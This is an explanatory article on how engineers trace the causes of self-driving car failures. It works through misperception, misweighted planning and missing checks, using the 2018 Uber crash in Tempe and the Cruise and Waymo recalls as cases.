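# Finding the cause when a self-driving car misbehaves: perception, judgement or a missing check

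## How a self-driving system decides, and three ways it can go wrong

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human at the controls. Companies such as Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, use these systems to carry passengers on public roads, and the title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates the scale. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, use much of the same technology but need a human to supervise them. When either kind of car misbehaves, its engineers have to find the cause before they can be confident that a software change will remove it. Regulators and crash investigators also look for causes, for their own purposes, but the car's visible behaviour is seldom enough to identify one.

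Suppose a driverless car fails to stop for a truck standing in its lane. The software may have missed the truck or classified it as a roadside sign. This is a misperception, a fault in which the system's description of the scene is wrong or incomplete. Or the description may have been accurate, but the system gave priority to another consideration, such as making progress or keeping a junction clear. This is a fault among competing factors, in which several considerations apply at once and the system puts the wrong one first. The third possibility is a missing check, in which nothing in the system required the car to stop. Perhaps no condition covered a truck in that position, or the software tested the condition but did not act on the result.

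A bystander would see the same thing in all of these cases, but the repairs have little in common. For example, better training images of trucks would not fix a planner that already had the truck in its input but assigned too low a penalty to hitting it.

### From sensors to steering

*Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025), written for the driverless-car developer Motional, lists the traditional stages in order: sensors, perception, tracking, prediction, rule-based planning and control.

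In such a system, cameras record the truck's colour and any writing on it, lidar measures its shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar measures its speed, even through rain, fog or dust. Perception turns this raw data into a compact description of objects, lanes, signals and free space. For this description, PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, lists boxes around objects, lane lines and the states of traffic lights. Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the truck becomes a single object with a position, a speed and a history. Prediction estimates what each object will do in the next few seconds, and should estimate that a parked truck will stay still. Planning uses all of this and the car's own position on the map to choose the car's path and speed. Control converts the plan into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

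Every handover loses some information. PlusAI warns that if perception doesn't label the truck, prediction and planning may never receive information about it, or may react too late. PlusAI is arguing for a rival design that it sells, but its point holds for any system in which planning works only from perception's summary.

Competing factors are easiest to see in the arithmetic of a planner. Many planners score each candidate path and take the one with the lowest cost, for instance

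cost = *a* × risk + *b* × delay

Suppose stopping behind the truck has risk 0 and delay 10, while squeezing past it has risk 2 and delay 1. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the weighted total is 10 for stopping and 7 for squeezing past, so the car squeezes past. If *a* is 5 instead, the total for squeezing past rises to 11, so the car stops, even though the perception output is the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and real planners use many more terms.

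Other designs first propose possible manoeuvres and then choose among them. Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, generates a broad set of possible behaviours and then ranks them. This approach can fail because the right manoeuvre is missing from the set or because it is ranked too low. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a learned planner that also samples many paths and selects one, and reports different kinds of fault on a single benchmark. In one scene, the planner's path hit a vehicle that came into view only partway through and that the perception encoder had missed. In another, the 60 proposals included feasible paths, but the selector ranked an unsafe one above them.

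*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a missing check, involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In a rollover test, a truck's trailer was tilted on a ramp, with the dump body raised, until a check on the roll angle stopped the mission. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping its load at the same tilt. The restart had created a new copy of the check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished dumping before then.

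### Written rules, learned parts and end-to-end models

A modular system consists of separate parts whose outputs engineers can read and replace. One part can mix neural networks with hand-written code, so the two are not split neatly between perception and planning. The prediction module of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 29,000 lines of code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how geometry calculations, map queries and filters surround the module's machine-learned estimates. A wrong prediction may therefore come from an ordinary programming mistake that new training data would not fix.

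Developers also constrain learned parts with explicit requirements. Aurora treats the clear provisions of the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver has to obey. At Waymo, a separate onboard layer checks each path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer AI-based too, so it is partly learned and can presumably have faults of its own.

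An end-to-end model, by contrast, is a neural network that developers train as a whole, from sensor data to driving path, with few or no fixed interfaces inside. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that, according to Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, the training signal flows from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Every part of the network therefore adjusts to the final driving result. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving brought this design to Tesla's city driving. In the release notes, which appear in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla claims that one network replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code.

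In a demonstration of that version covered by InsideEVs, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that version 11 had code for roundabouts and version 12 had none. At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign, drove over the painted marker and did not halt. With explicit code, an engineer could check whether the stop-sign rule had run, but a single network has no separate rule to check. Elluswamy cited Tesla data that only 0.5 percent of humans actually stop at stop signs, so it is plausible that the car was imitating human drivers, though the drive alone cannot confirm this.

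So an end-to-end model can still miss a truck or give it too little weight, but an investigator may find no object list that omits the truck and no cost term that someone set too low. Some designs keep part of that record. The developers of Autoware, another open-source system, describe a version in which perception and planning are both learned and can be trained together, with an interface between them that makes debugging and testing easier. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no ready human meaning) from one component to the next, alongside readable objects, attributes and road elements. The readable information helps, but an error could travel through the embeddings while the objects look correct.

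General Motors claims in *Compound AI* that the whole industry is converging on mixtures of this kind. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that his competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Both companies, like Tesla, are defending the architecture they chose. An outsider would want to compare how often, and how fast, engineers on each design find the true cause of a fault.

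### Why the symptom does not identify the cause

In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) use a standard puzzle in this field, the failure to stop, to illustrate what they call non-unique causality. A car may hit the vehicle ahead because perception failed to detect it, or because a misconfigured control module never sent the signal to brake, and the two collisions can look identical from outside.

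An error in one part of the system can also look like a fault in a later part. Zheng and colleagues trace a real Apollo bug in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle despite having ample room to overtake. The planner was responding sensibly to a false prediction that the other vehicle would get in the way, though the car's behaviour made the planner look too timid. The false prediction came from a filter that programmers had added to prevent excessive caution. The filter was supposed to discard lane changes from the predicted paths of nearby vehicles, but it also discarded valid paths. The repair narrowed one condition so that the filter applied only to lane changes to the left or right.

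Most end-to-end models still run perception, prediction and planning in that order inside the network, and Jia, You and colleagues observe that errors accumulate along the sequence in these models too.

Later parts can hide an earlier error as well as pass it on. A tracker may keep track of the truck through several camera frames in which the detector lost it, so the car stops normally and no one notices the fault. A safety layer may block a bad path and brake hard, and the log then shows an abrupt stop that appears to be the layer's fault. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify each anomaly in a recording as a source fault, a propagated effect, a compensatory response or a coincidence. This is hard even with full access to the software. Their diagnostic tool rarely misidentified the faulty module, but when it did, it mostly confused neighbouring modules, often because an upstream fault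 had first appeared in planning or control.

Each module may also run hundreds or thousands of times during a single test scenario, Shaw and colleagues point out, and an engineer has to find the runs that mattered. One common method for ordinary software ranks pieces of code by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. This ranking is little help in a driving system because most modules run in every test. The software also doesn't usually crash at the moment of the mistake, but continues to drive the car.

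A self-driving car's actions change what it senses next, which engineers call a closed loop. If the car brakes half a second late for a truck, the next camera frame shows the truck closer and from a different angle, and the car has fewer safe paths left. By impact, the recording may contain dozens of abnormal outputs, most of them consequences of an earlier error. Rerunning the scenario does not always help, because the same test can come out differently depending on the order and timing of inputs, the simulator and even the operating system's scheduling.

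### Locating, explaining and repairing

Debugging covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. Shaw and colleagues define locating a fault as finding the smallest set of elements (modules, messages or lines of code) on which the failure depends. Explaining it means describing, in a way a human can follow, why the failure occurs and how it spreads through the system. Repairing it means finding the smallest set of changes after which the failure no longer occurs. Taken literally, that last definition is lenient, because a change that keeps the car from driving at all would also prevent the failure. The study does warn elsewhere that a repair can move a failure into another scenario, and retraining a network carries that risk in particular.

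Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next, as the Volvo truck incidents show. Seegers and colleagues built language-model agents that read a recording and the source code and propose ranked causes, then tested them on 12 past incidents with known fixes. In 10 of the 12, the agents' top three hypotheses included a file that the real fix had changed. Two engineers from the driving-software team then judged whether any of the three hypotheses identified the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine incidents, the other in four. In three incidents, the agents pointed to the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted the explanation. In another, both engineers accepted the explanation, but none of the code locations the agents proposed matched the fix, which spanned 17 files.

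Twelve incidents from one codebase are too few to estimate general rates. But the two engineers disagreed about whether an explanation was correct in five of the twelve, even though both could see the known fix. If insiders can disagree that often, an outsider should not expect certainty from a company's one-paragraph account of a failure.

Published research offers limited help. Shaw and colleagues searched for work on debugging automated driving from January 2015 to February 2025, screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results and kept 15 papers. Only six of the 15 evaluated a method on real-world data or in an industrial setting. Several surveys already covered testing, which reveals that a failure exists, but the team found no earlier review of debugging. The count covers only modular systems and excludes both general research on explaining neural networks and companies' private work.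 It still supports the study's main finding that researchers have given far more attention to exposing faults than to tracing them.

At that time no automated tool could pinpoint the lines of code behind a driving failure. The newer tool from Zheng and colleagues narrows the search to a few classes, which are units of code larger than functions. Using a recording of the failure, it placed the faulty class among its top five candidates for seven of nine real Apollo bugs.

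### What logs, replay and simulation provide

Investigators often start with very little information. Seegers and colleagues write that a typical ticket at Volvo reports only that a truck stopped unexpectedly or failed to change state, and the time on it can be several minutes after the fault began. The investigator has to find the few relevant seconds in the vehicle's recording, which contains gigabytes of sensor signals, state changes and text messages for a few minutes of driving.

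A good log records what each module produced and when. For the truck in the lane, it can show whether the perception module listed an object there, what movement the prediction module forecast for it and which path the planner chose. That may be enough to tell a misperception from an error in weighing competing factors. A missing check is harder to find in a log, because a check that never ran may leave no entry.

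One of the Volvo incidents involved such an absence. A mining truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, which represented a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The person who filed the ticket had noticed the truck briefly exceeding the limit and blamed the speed control. But the software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so the brief excess had switched off the search, and the edge was missing from the truck's description of the scene. The fault was arguably both a misperception and a missing check, because a badly designed condition had left the description incomplete. A single language-model agent working with the same data followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect.

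Engineers can go beyond reading logs by replaying recorded sensor data through the software, perhaps a corrected version, to see whether perception now lists the truck. Replay works well for examining a particular moment, but it cannot show how the drive would have continued, because the other road users in a recording don't react to the car. Waymo considers replay insufficient for that reason and relies on closed-loop simulation, where simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves. Engineers can also use simulation for counterfactual tests, replacing one module's output with a correct one to see whether the failure disappears.

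The drawback is that part of the evidence is now synthetic. In a demonstration of its World Model, Waymo (2026) starts with a real event and continues it with camera and lidar images from a generative model. If the simulated car stops for the truck, the new software may have fixed the fault, or the generated truck may have been easier to detect than the real one.

### Technical cause and "probable cause"

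For an engineer, the cause is roughly whatever has to change for the failure to stop. Official bodies use the word differently. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, makes recommendations and concludes an investigation with a statement of "probable cause". The Board can name a software fault, an inattentive safety driver or a company's weak oversight, and it does not have to identify a line of code. It does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In American criminal law, "probable cause" means the grounds that police need for an arrest or a search.

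The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, asks whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that decides its vehicle has such a defect files a recall report on the defect and its remedy. The report may describe the defect only as behaviour, for example that the car can enter a closed lane. A court deciding liability considers whether someone breached a duty. Any of these bodies can reach a sound conclusion even if the technical fault is still unknown. Engineers can also find and correct a faulty threshold without settling whether their company should have caught it before release.

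## Tempe, 2018: an unstable classification, an unconsidered pedestrian and a delayed brake

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times.

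The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own records to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash. Investigators found that the software misperceived Herzberg, repeatedly changing its classification of her. They also found that the design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, which is a kind of missing check. Uber's engineers had weighed the danger of braking unnecessarily against the danger of braking late, and had chosen to delay braking.

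### The last six seconds

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its "goal" and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's classification. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of following that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new. It classified objects it could not identify as "other" and gave them no goal. It predicted that these objects would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

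The following timeline comes from the NTSB's final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between static and along the left lane | None |
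| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel |

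When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead of the car, where two left-turn lanes begin. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had walked into the lane next to the car's. The software had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds, long enough to build a short tracking history, and it predicted that she would travel along that lane with the traffic. Each later change of classification erased that history, and the software went back to predicting that she would stay still.

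At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane and planned to pass to her right, the direction she was walking. That plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later, and the software registered an imminent collision only then. The car had lost a little speed by that point, but only because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. It's unclear from the data whether the gradual slowdown in response to the pedestrian began before the operator took the wheel. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

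### Why the records were so informative

Uber's system was modular, and at each moment it recorded a readable classification, the sensor behind it, a predicted path and a plan. Investigators could therefore see that the sensors detected Herzberg early, that the software mispredicted her path for more than four seconds, and that it did not brake hard even after the prediction was right.

In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary account that the system had identified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. That sequence suggests that the software's classification was gradually improving. The more detailed final timeline shows that the classification switched back and forth and that the system lost her tracking history each time, which points to a different repair.

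Most of this evidence came from Uber, which gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, lists Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo director alongside the NTSB investigator in the group that examined the automation. The investigators checked the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, and the records agreed. The investigators had no comparable second source for the classifications and predicted paths.

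The records also did not show why the classification was unstable. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) notes that machine-learning components detected and classified objects and predicted their paths. The NTSB observed that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS, but did not trace the changing labels to a cause inside those components. The loss of history was easier to explain because it followed from a stated rule.

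### If the classification had been stable

The NTSB found that the software could not predict Herzberg's path for a combination of three reasons: it never classified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The report does not estimate what would have happened if Uber had corrected only one of these, so that has to be inferred from the software's rules.

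A stable and correct classification would probably have prevented the crash. Even without a crossing goal, the old software could sometimes predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, provided that it detected the person continuously and kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The car also had room to stop. A rough calculation from its speed that night and the software's braking limits suggests that it needed to start braking no later than a little over two seconds before impact, and the lidar had detected the pedestrian three seconds before that point. Prevention is not certain because the NTSB said only that the software "might" have predicted such a crossing.

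A stable classification looks less helpful when the label is wrong. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle continuously from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second of history to use. Throughout that second, it predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane, although Herzberg was walking across it. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assumed for her than to her actual movement.

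The same evidence makes it doubtful that keeping the tracking history each time the label changed would have been enough. The software would by then have had several seconds of sideways movement to work with instead of one second, which might have changed the prediction. But nobody published a test of that change on its own.

### If the software had allowed for crossing outside a crosswalk

Uber knew that people crossed the road in the middle of a block. Its operator training used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. But the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

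If Uber had only added a crossing goal for pedestrians, the crash would probably still have happened. The new goal would have applied only to objects that the software classified as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. A broader rule, under which a bicycle or an unidentified object might also cross the road, would have had a better chance of preventing the crash, because those were among the labels the software gave her.

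One passage in the NTSB's report complicates this inference. According to that passage, the system failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, which would mean the design gap also caused the misperception. Elsewhere the report lists the two as separate limitations, and it doesn't describe how the location could have affected the classification. If the location did affect it, allowing for jaywalkers might have corrected the classification as well.

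### If the car had braked when it detected the emergency

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required either a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Limiting this rate of change, called jerk, prevents sudden braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms making the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

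After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

Because of this second rule, removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the collision was already unavoidable within the software's limits, so the car would only have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. The operator might have reacted to the alert, but she looked up about a second before impact anyway.

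IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* argued that the car could still have braked hard at this point to soften the collision. The NTSB's figures support this, although the NTSB did not calculate an alternative impact speed. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed on reaching Herzberg's position would have been

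√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. However, the limit on jerk would have prevented this. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the time that remained. With that limit still in force, the impact speed would have been somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. So Uber would have had to change three settings (the delay, the rule against braking to soften an impact and the jerk limit) to get most of the benefit.

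These figures are rough, and they leave out the extra time a slower car would have given Herzberg to walk clear. Volvo's simulations suggest that this time could matter. The XC90 had factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber designed its system to switch both off whenever the ADS was in control. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

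Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle and no reaction from the driver. The car's emergency braking came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 because it slowed enough for her to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

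The NTSB therefore had good grounds to conclude that the rule against braking in an unavoidable crash had made testing on public roads riskier, and that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Better braking could have saved Herzberg, or at least reduced the force of the impact, even if the software had kept misclassifying her until the last 1.2 seconds.

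### Why the probable cause was the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show during the entire drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log had no record of this. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and kept looking down for the next 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

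The Board listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and about five months before the crash Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

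The finding about the operator is sound, since she could probably have prevented the crash. But even if she had been paying attention, the software's mistakes would have remained and could have recurred the next time an operator looked away. Uber's design also relied on her but gave her little help. The software did not warn her when it began to hold back braking, and its alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

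Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019). Ryan writes that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed each part of the design that the NTSB later criticised. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. Uber gradually shortened the one-second delay and then removed it. The car could brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. After Uber moved its own radars to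 another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on during automated driving.

Uber also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department. The new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with a maximum of 45 mph in Tempe. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. This is encouraging but weak evidence about faster roads, where the car has less time to check a hazard and an unnecessary hard stop is more dangerous.

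When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross, began braking with more than 4 seconds left and avoided her. The emergency braking rules would hardly have mattered in the simulation, because the software had ample time for controlled braking.

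Uber ran the simulation itself, using the sensor data recorded in the crash. According to the NTSB's factual report, the software version it used contained all the technical corrections "as well as other changes". Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. The result is good evidence that the new software as a whole would have handled this crossing. It cannot show whether the preserved history, the crossing goal or a better classifier was decisive, because Uber did not report a rerun with only one of them in place.

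## Three objects that were detected but misjudged: a bus, a towed truck and a pole

In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying what it had detected. In three later and much milder cases, the software detected the object but then estimated something about it incorrectly. A Cruise car misjudged how a city bus was moving, two Waymo cars misjudged where a towed pickup truck would go, and another Waymo car misjudged how much harm hitting a telephone pole would do. Nobody was hurt, and each company began installing a fix within nine days.

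### The articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It pulled out from a stop and then came to a halt, which Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes as reasonable and predictable behaviour. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

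According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the automated driving system at first perceived both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down. The software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front section, which it assumed was still moving forward. The car reacted to the predicted movement of the hidden front section instead of the visible slowing of the rear section.

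Misjudging the bus for even a few seconds can cause a collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car is 10 metres behind the bus, both are travelling at 6 metres per second, and the bus brakes at 2 m/s². The bus stops after 3 seconds and 9 metres. If the car holds its speed for those 3 seconds because it expects the bus to keep moving, it covers 18 metres and ends up 1 metre from the bus. Even if it then braked at 7 m/s², it would hit the bus at more than 4 metres per second.

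Cruise called this a prediction error, but the software was wrong about both what the bus was doing and what it would do next. An engineer who checked only whether the system had detected the bus would have found nothing wrong.

Cruise assembled a team within an hour of the crash, and two days later it had updated the software on all 300 affected systems. Its engineers then used driving data and simulations to look for other situations in which the fault could cause a crash. Cruise concluded that the crash had required a rare combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed. It added that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind.

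That mileage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty part of the software arrived with a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The miles Cruise drove before that release don't show how rare the fault was. The recall covers no older version, which suggests a regression, meaning a behaviour that worked before a software change and failed after it.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, explains the crash differently in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model had rejected correct lidar data. She treats the crash as an example of "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as its surroundings change, for instance when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

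In both accounts, the software gave more weight to a model of the bus than to what the sensors could measure. The repairs would differ, because correcting the assumed length of a bus would not change how the software treats a hidden front section. Cruise's version fits the known facts better, because Cruise's cars encountered buses like this one every day, and a fault that first appeared in a particular release seems more likely to be a new mistake than drift. But Cruise published neither the logs nor the code, so an outsider cannot rule out Cummings's version.

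### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and neither Waymo car was carrying riders, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

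Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to the unusual angle of a towed pickup, whose motion Waymo's software predicted incorrectly. The pickup was facing backwards, so its front axle was at the rear. Its front wheels were steered sharply to one side, which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck instead of in line behind it.

Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer normally does, or move off in the direction its body was pointing. Either forecast could have made the car's lane look clear. A simpler forecast, that the pickup would keep its current angle and position relative to the tow truck, would have been about right. In San Francisco, too, the visible rear of the bus was a better guide than the software's model of how the two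 sections moved together.

Waymo referred the collisions to its internal field-safety process and began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the crashes. By 12 January 2024 it had updated all 444 affected systems. Waymo discussed the crashes with NHTSA on five dates between December and February. On 7 February, almost four weeks after the updates were finished, its Safety Board decided to file a recall.

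Waymo used the word "improperly" in both of its accounts to describe the tow truck or the way it was towing the pickup. Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, objected to this kind of language. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he argues that companies have a strong incentive to blame others, and points out that a recall by definition means the product had a safety defect. He is right that the tow truck's behaviour does not excuse the software. The pickup was moving slowly enough for two cars to catch up with it, and it was partly in their lane.

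### The telephone pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into an alley in Phoenix on its way to pick up a passenger. Wooden poles stood along both sides of the alley, level with the road instead of on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The car hit one of the poles at 8 mph as it pulled over.

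Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions under which such a collision could happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

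The car had therefore detected the pole but given it the wrong score. Waymo does not define the score in the recall report, but it presumably estimates the damage that a collision with the object would cause.

In an older Waymo patent application, *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018) explain why a developer would want such an estimate. They observe that automated cars often stop abruptly or swerve for things they could safely drive over, such as paper or a plastic bag. They propose a classifier that would estimate how likely an object is to be "drivable", trained partly on whether other vehicles had driven over similar objects. The car would drive over the object only if the estimate passed a threshold, such as 90 percent.

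The patent application does not explain the crash, because a company need not build what it describes in one. The proposed design would probably have kept the car from hitting the pole. It filters out objects near or above bumper height before they reach the classifier, because no car should drive over anything that tall. Either the system on the road in 2024 had no such filter, or the filter did not work for this pole.

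### How a planner can choose to hit something it has detected

A planner that compares costs can choose a collision even when every weight in its formula is sensible. Suppose a planner scores each option as

cost = chance of contact × damage + inconvenience

and has to choose where to stop in an alley. All the numbers here are illustrative, and Waymo has not published the formula it uses.

| Option | Chance of contact | Inconvenience | Cost if damage is 100 | Cost if damage is 2 |
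|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over where the pole stands | 1 | 1 | 101 | 3 |
| Stop in the middle of the alley | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drive on to a clear space | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a realistic damage value of 100, the car stops in the middle of the alley. With a value of 2, or any other value below 5, the planner chooses to hit the pole, even though it calculates that contact is certain. The planner weighs the options correctly, but the description of the pole it receives is wrong. To a bystander, the fault would seem to lie in how the car weighs competing factors, because it appears to put parking neatly ahead of avoiding a collision.

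An engineer who blamed the planner might triple the weight on damage. The penalty for pulling over would then be 7, and the car would avoid the pole. But it would also stop in the middle of the alley for a cardboard box whose correct damage score is 2. Correcting the pole's damage score avoids this side effect.

The map can also prevent the crash. If it marks a hard road edge in front of the pole, and the planner treats that edge as a limit the car may not cross, the planner removes the first option from the table before comparing any costs. The Phoenix map lacked this edge. The edge would have kept the car away from the pole even with the wrong score, so its absence resembles a missing check.

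Waymo repaired both the software and the map. It began installing the new software on 29 May, eight days after the crash, and by 6 June all 672 affected systems had it, along with a map with hard edges near poles. Waymo describes the software change only as an improved response to poles and similar permanent objects. Hope (2024), in *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole*, cites a report in The Verge that the update would correct the error behind the low score.

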